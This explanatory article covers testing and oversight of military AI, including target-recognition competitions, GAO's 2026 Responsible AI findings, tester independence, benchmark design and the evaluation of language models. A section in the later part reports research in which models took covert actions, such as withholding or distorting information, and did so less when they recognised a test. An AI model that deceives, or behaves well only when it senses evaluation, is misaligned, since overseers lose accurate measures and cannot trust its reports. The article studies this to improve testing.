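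Testing in combat has an advantage over a fixed test set because it presents the enemy's actual camouflage, weather and tactics. Maven's developers learned more about tanks in snow from a few weeks of the war in Ukraine than from years of footage of the Middle East. But a competition tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose ten companies enter equally good networks, each of which identifies 80% of targets, and every network is tested on 50 targets. By chance, the best of the ten will on average identify about 44, or 88%. That is about eight points too high, and an army would need a second test on new targets to find the winner's true accuracy. Combat also gives poor evidence on some of the worst errors, because a unit that has struck the wrong vehicle may never find out.

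Under the plan, West's organisation would handle technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Testers who work beside the users will notice practical problems quickly, but they will also report to commanders whose task is to get autonomous systems into service.

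### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. The policy began with ethical principles in 2020. A 2021 memorandum turned them into six tenets, and a 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort to put them into practice. The department expected the policy to speed up adoption, because people would take up AI faster if they had reason to trust it.

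Twenty-nine of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete as of April 2026. The division in charge of the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while their office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, was being restructured. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still has no charter requiring it to meet. Military Times reports that, during this gap, officials from four parts of the department had problems that more collaboration could have eased.

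GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, about one AI project each. Automatic target recognition was among the projects. The answers were uneven:

- Six officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not.
- Four said the requirements for their project were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
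- Seven said someone would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know.
- Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

The ten projects are a small part of the 378 that the department had counted by February, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports GAO's caution that findings from the sample cannot be generalised to the rest. Some projects were at an early stage, so officials might reasonably not yet have known how they would be monitored. GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, so the results cannot show what the January 2026 strategy changed. GAO asked officials about procedures, and a project could have an oversight body, a monitoring plan and a list of risks and still use a network that mislabels one lorry in ten.

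The results still show what nobody can know. A project without continuous monitoring will not detect distribution shift until something goes visibly wrong. If a requirement does not mention reliability, a tester has no standard for failing an unreliable system. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo rather than a department instruction, so officials can depart from them without breaking a rule.

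The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. In September, three senators had written that agencies seemed to be putting adopting AI ahead of governing it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagrees that the two compete. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations.

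### What makes a tester independent

A test office may depend on the people whose work it judges. The Responsible AI Division is an example. Its officials told GAO that their task was to accelerate adoption through rigorous assessment and to streamline regulatory barriers. Its parent office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose organisation develops technology. These arrangements would give a tester reasons to soften results, though they don't prove that anyone has done so.

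Money is the most familiar source of pressure on testers. If a programme pays for its own tests, every extra week of field testing comes out of the budget for building the system, and a bad result may end the programme that pays the testers. A commercial laboratory hired by the supplier wants to be hired again. In 1983 Congress addressed this by having DOT&E report directly to the secretary and to Congress, so that a programme manager could not withhold a bad report. That protection is still law, but with 30 civilian posts the office can read far fewer test plans than before.

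Whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as success. Suppose a network is given 100 vehicles to identify, labels 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and returns "unsure" for the other 20. The supplier can truthfully report 88% accuracy on the vehicles the network labelled, but an officer who needs an answer every time gets a correct one for only 70% of vehicles. A supplier can also choose the benchmark on which its product does best, so buyers complain about vendors' own figures even when they are accurate.

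One remedy is a government evaluation harness, the software that sends test cases to a model, records the answers and calculates the scores. If the government owns the harness, every supplier faces the same cases, time limits and scoring rules, and the government can rerun the test after each update without asking the supplier. Government staff still have to write good cases. If they put cars, buses and launchers in one "vehicle" class, that mistake will affect the test of every product.

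The test pictures need protection too, because a supplier that has seen them can train on them. A military tester can send the supplier a description of the failures ("launchers under snow, seen from above 2,000 metres") and a few sample pictures, then retire those samples from the test. The supplier gets less information than it would like, and the army has to keep collecting new pictures to replace the retired ones.

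A tester can examine only what the contract allows, which can range from queries alone to the weights and training data. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force told GAO its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. For the Marine Corps, the problem was that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified networks. A ministry has the most influence over access before it signs, because afterwards the supplier can charge for each concession or refuse it. The contract would need to give testers the right to examine every new version, keep the results, and share them with other parts of the government.

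Access is of little use to an agency without experts who can interpret the results. It may own the test harness and the data and still have to ask the supplier what a low score means. In another 2026 report, GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases by federal agencies. According to the trade press, agencies described having little access to experts who could assess a vendor's system.

Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, covers more systems than Directive 3000.09. It applies to AI across defence, including tools that only recommend targets and tools that schedule lorry repairs. Senior officers in each part of the ministry must ensure that its projects comply, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes an ethics panel, established in 2021, that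 offers outside advice, scrutiny and challenge. But the responsible officers work for the organisations whose projects they oversee, and Britain has no direct counterpart to DOT&E, which must by law report on tests to the legislature.

### When the component is a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An officer might ask the language model in the Maven Smart System for all launchers reported near a certain road since midnight. If it leaves out a launcher or copies a coordinate wrongly, the answer will be wrong even if the vision network labeled the launcher correctly.

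Such models change often. Maven's 90-day software cycle already left little time for testing, and the strategy's target for adopting new models is 30 days. Regression testing, which takes less work than repeating every test, gives the old and new versions the same questions and compares their answers. The total scores can hide changes in which questions a model gets wrong. Suppose both versions answer 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, but the new one fails on 30 that the old one got right and succeeds on 30 that the old one got wrong. An officer who had learned which questions the old version handled badly now has 30 new ones to discover, so testers should report the changed answers as well as the score.

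A language model also has no fixed task to test. A vehicle classifier has a list of labels, and its errors fit in a confusion matrix. A language model accepts any question, and its answer may depend on the wording, the documents it has been given and the other programs it can operate. Testers therefore have to choose a set of jobs and measure how well the model does them. For the question about launchers near the road, they could fill a database with known detections, ask in 20 different ways, and count the launchers that the model omits, invents or puts in the wrong place. The result would support using the model for that job but would provide little evidence of how well it compares two strike plans.

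The most awkward difference is that some language models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to consult written rules against deception before acting. In o3, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

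The improvement may be smaller outside a test, because the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like an evaluation. The researchers found evidence that this recognition reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, and they concluded that recognition may explain part of the improvement.

The effect on a test result is simple to calculate. Suppose a model gives a misleading report with probability q in real use, recognises a test with probability r, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The testers will measure

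q × (1 − r).

With q = 2% and r = 90%, they will measure 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many trials will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. They can't calculate q from the result because they don't know r, and a model may not mention in its reasoning that it has noticed anything. The problem resembles a backdoor, except that nobody planted it. The experiments used artificial situations and models from 2025, so they do not establish how often a current model in a command system would behave this way.

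Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by replaying real requests from exercises, with real map data and the usual spelling mistakes. They can also keep checking a sample of its answers after it enters service, when there is no separate test to recognise. This is another reason to monitor systems in service, but three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs.

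### Who may set limits on use

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted models available for every lawful purpose. According to GAO, the January strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. NSPM-11 goes further and orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and on 13 October asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case.

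The government argues that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force, and that a company should not be able to switch off a system in wartime. Bondar and Mande take a similar view of command software in general, and would have the government own it to protect it from a chief executive's decisions. Part of Anthropic's argument was that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, which is a claim about error rates. The company selling the model and the department that wants to use it are both poorly placed to settle that claim, but an independent tester with access to the model and to realistic tasks could at least examine it.

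Whether the supplier or the department sets a limit, someone has to check that users keep to it. Once a model runs on a classified network, the supplier may be unable to see how officers use it, and so has to take the department's word that they are following its terms. The department can inspect its own logs, but then it is checking its own use. The wording of the limit also matters. If software that lists targets counts as decision support and not as part of a weapon, the two sides could both accept a ban on fully autonomous weapons and still disagree about whether anyone had broken it.
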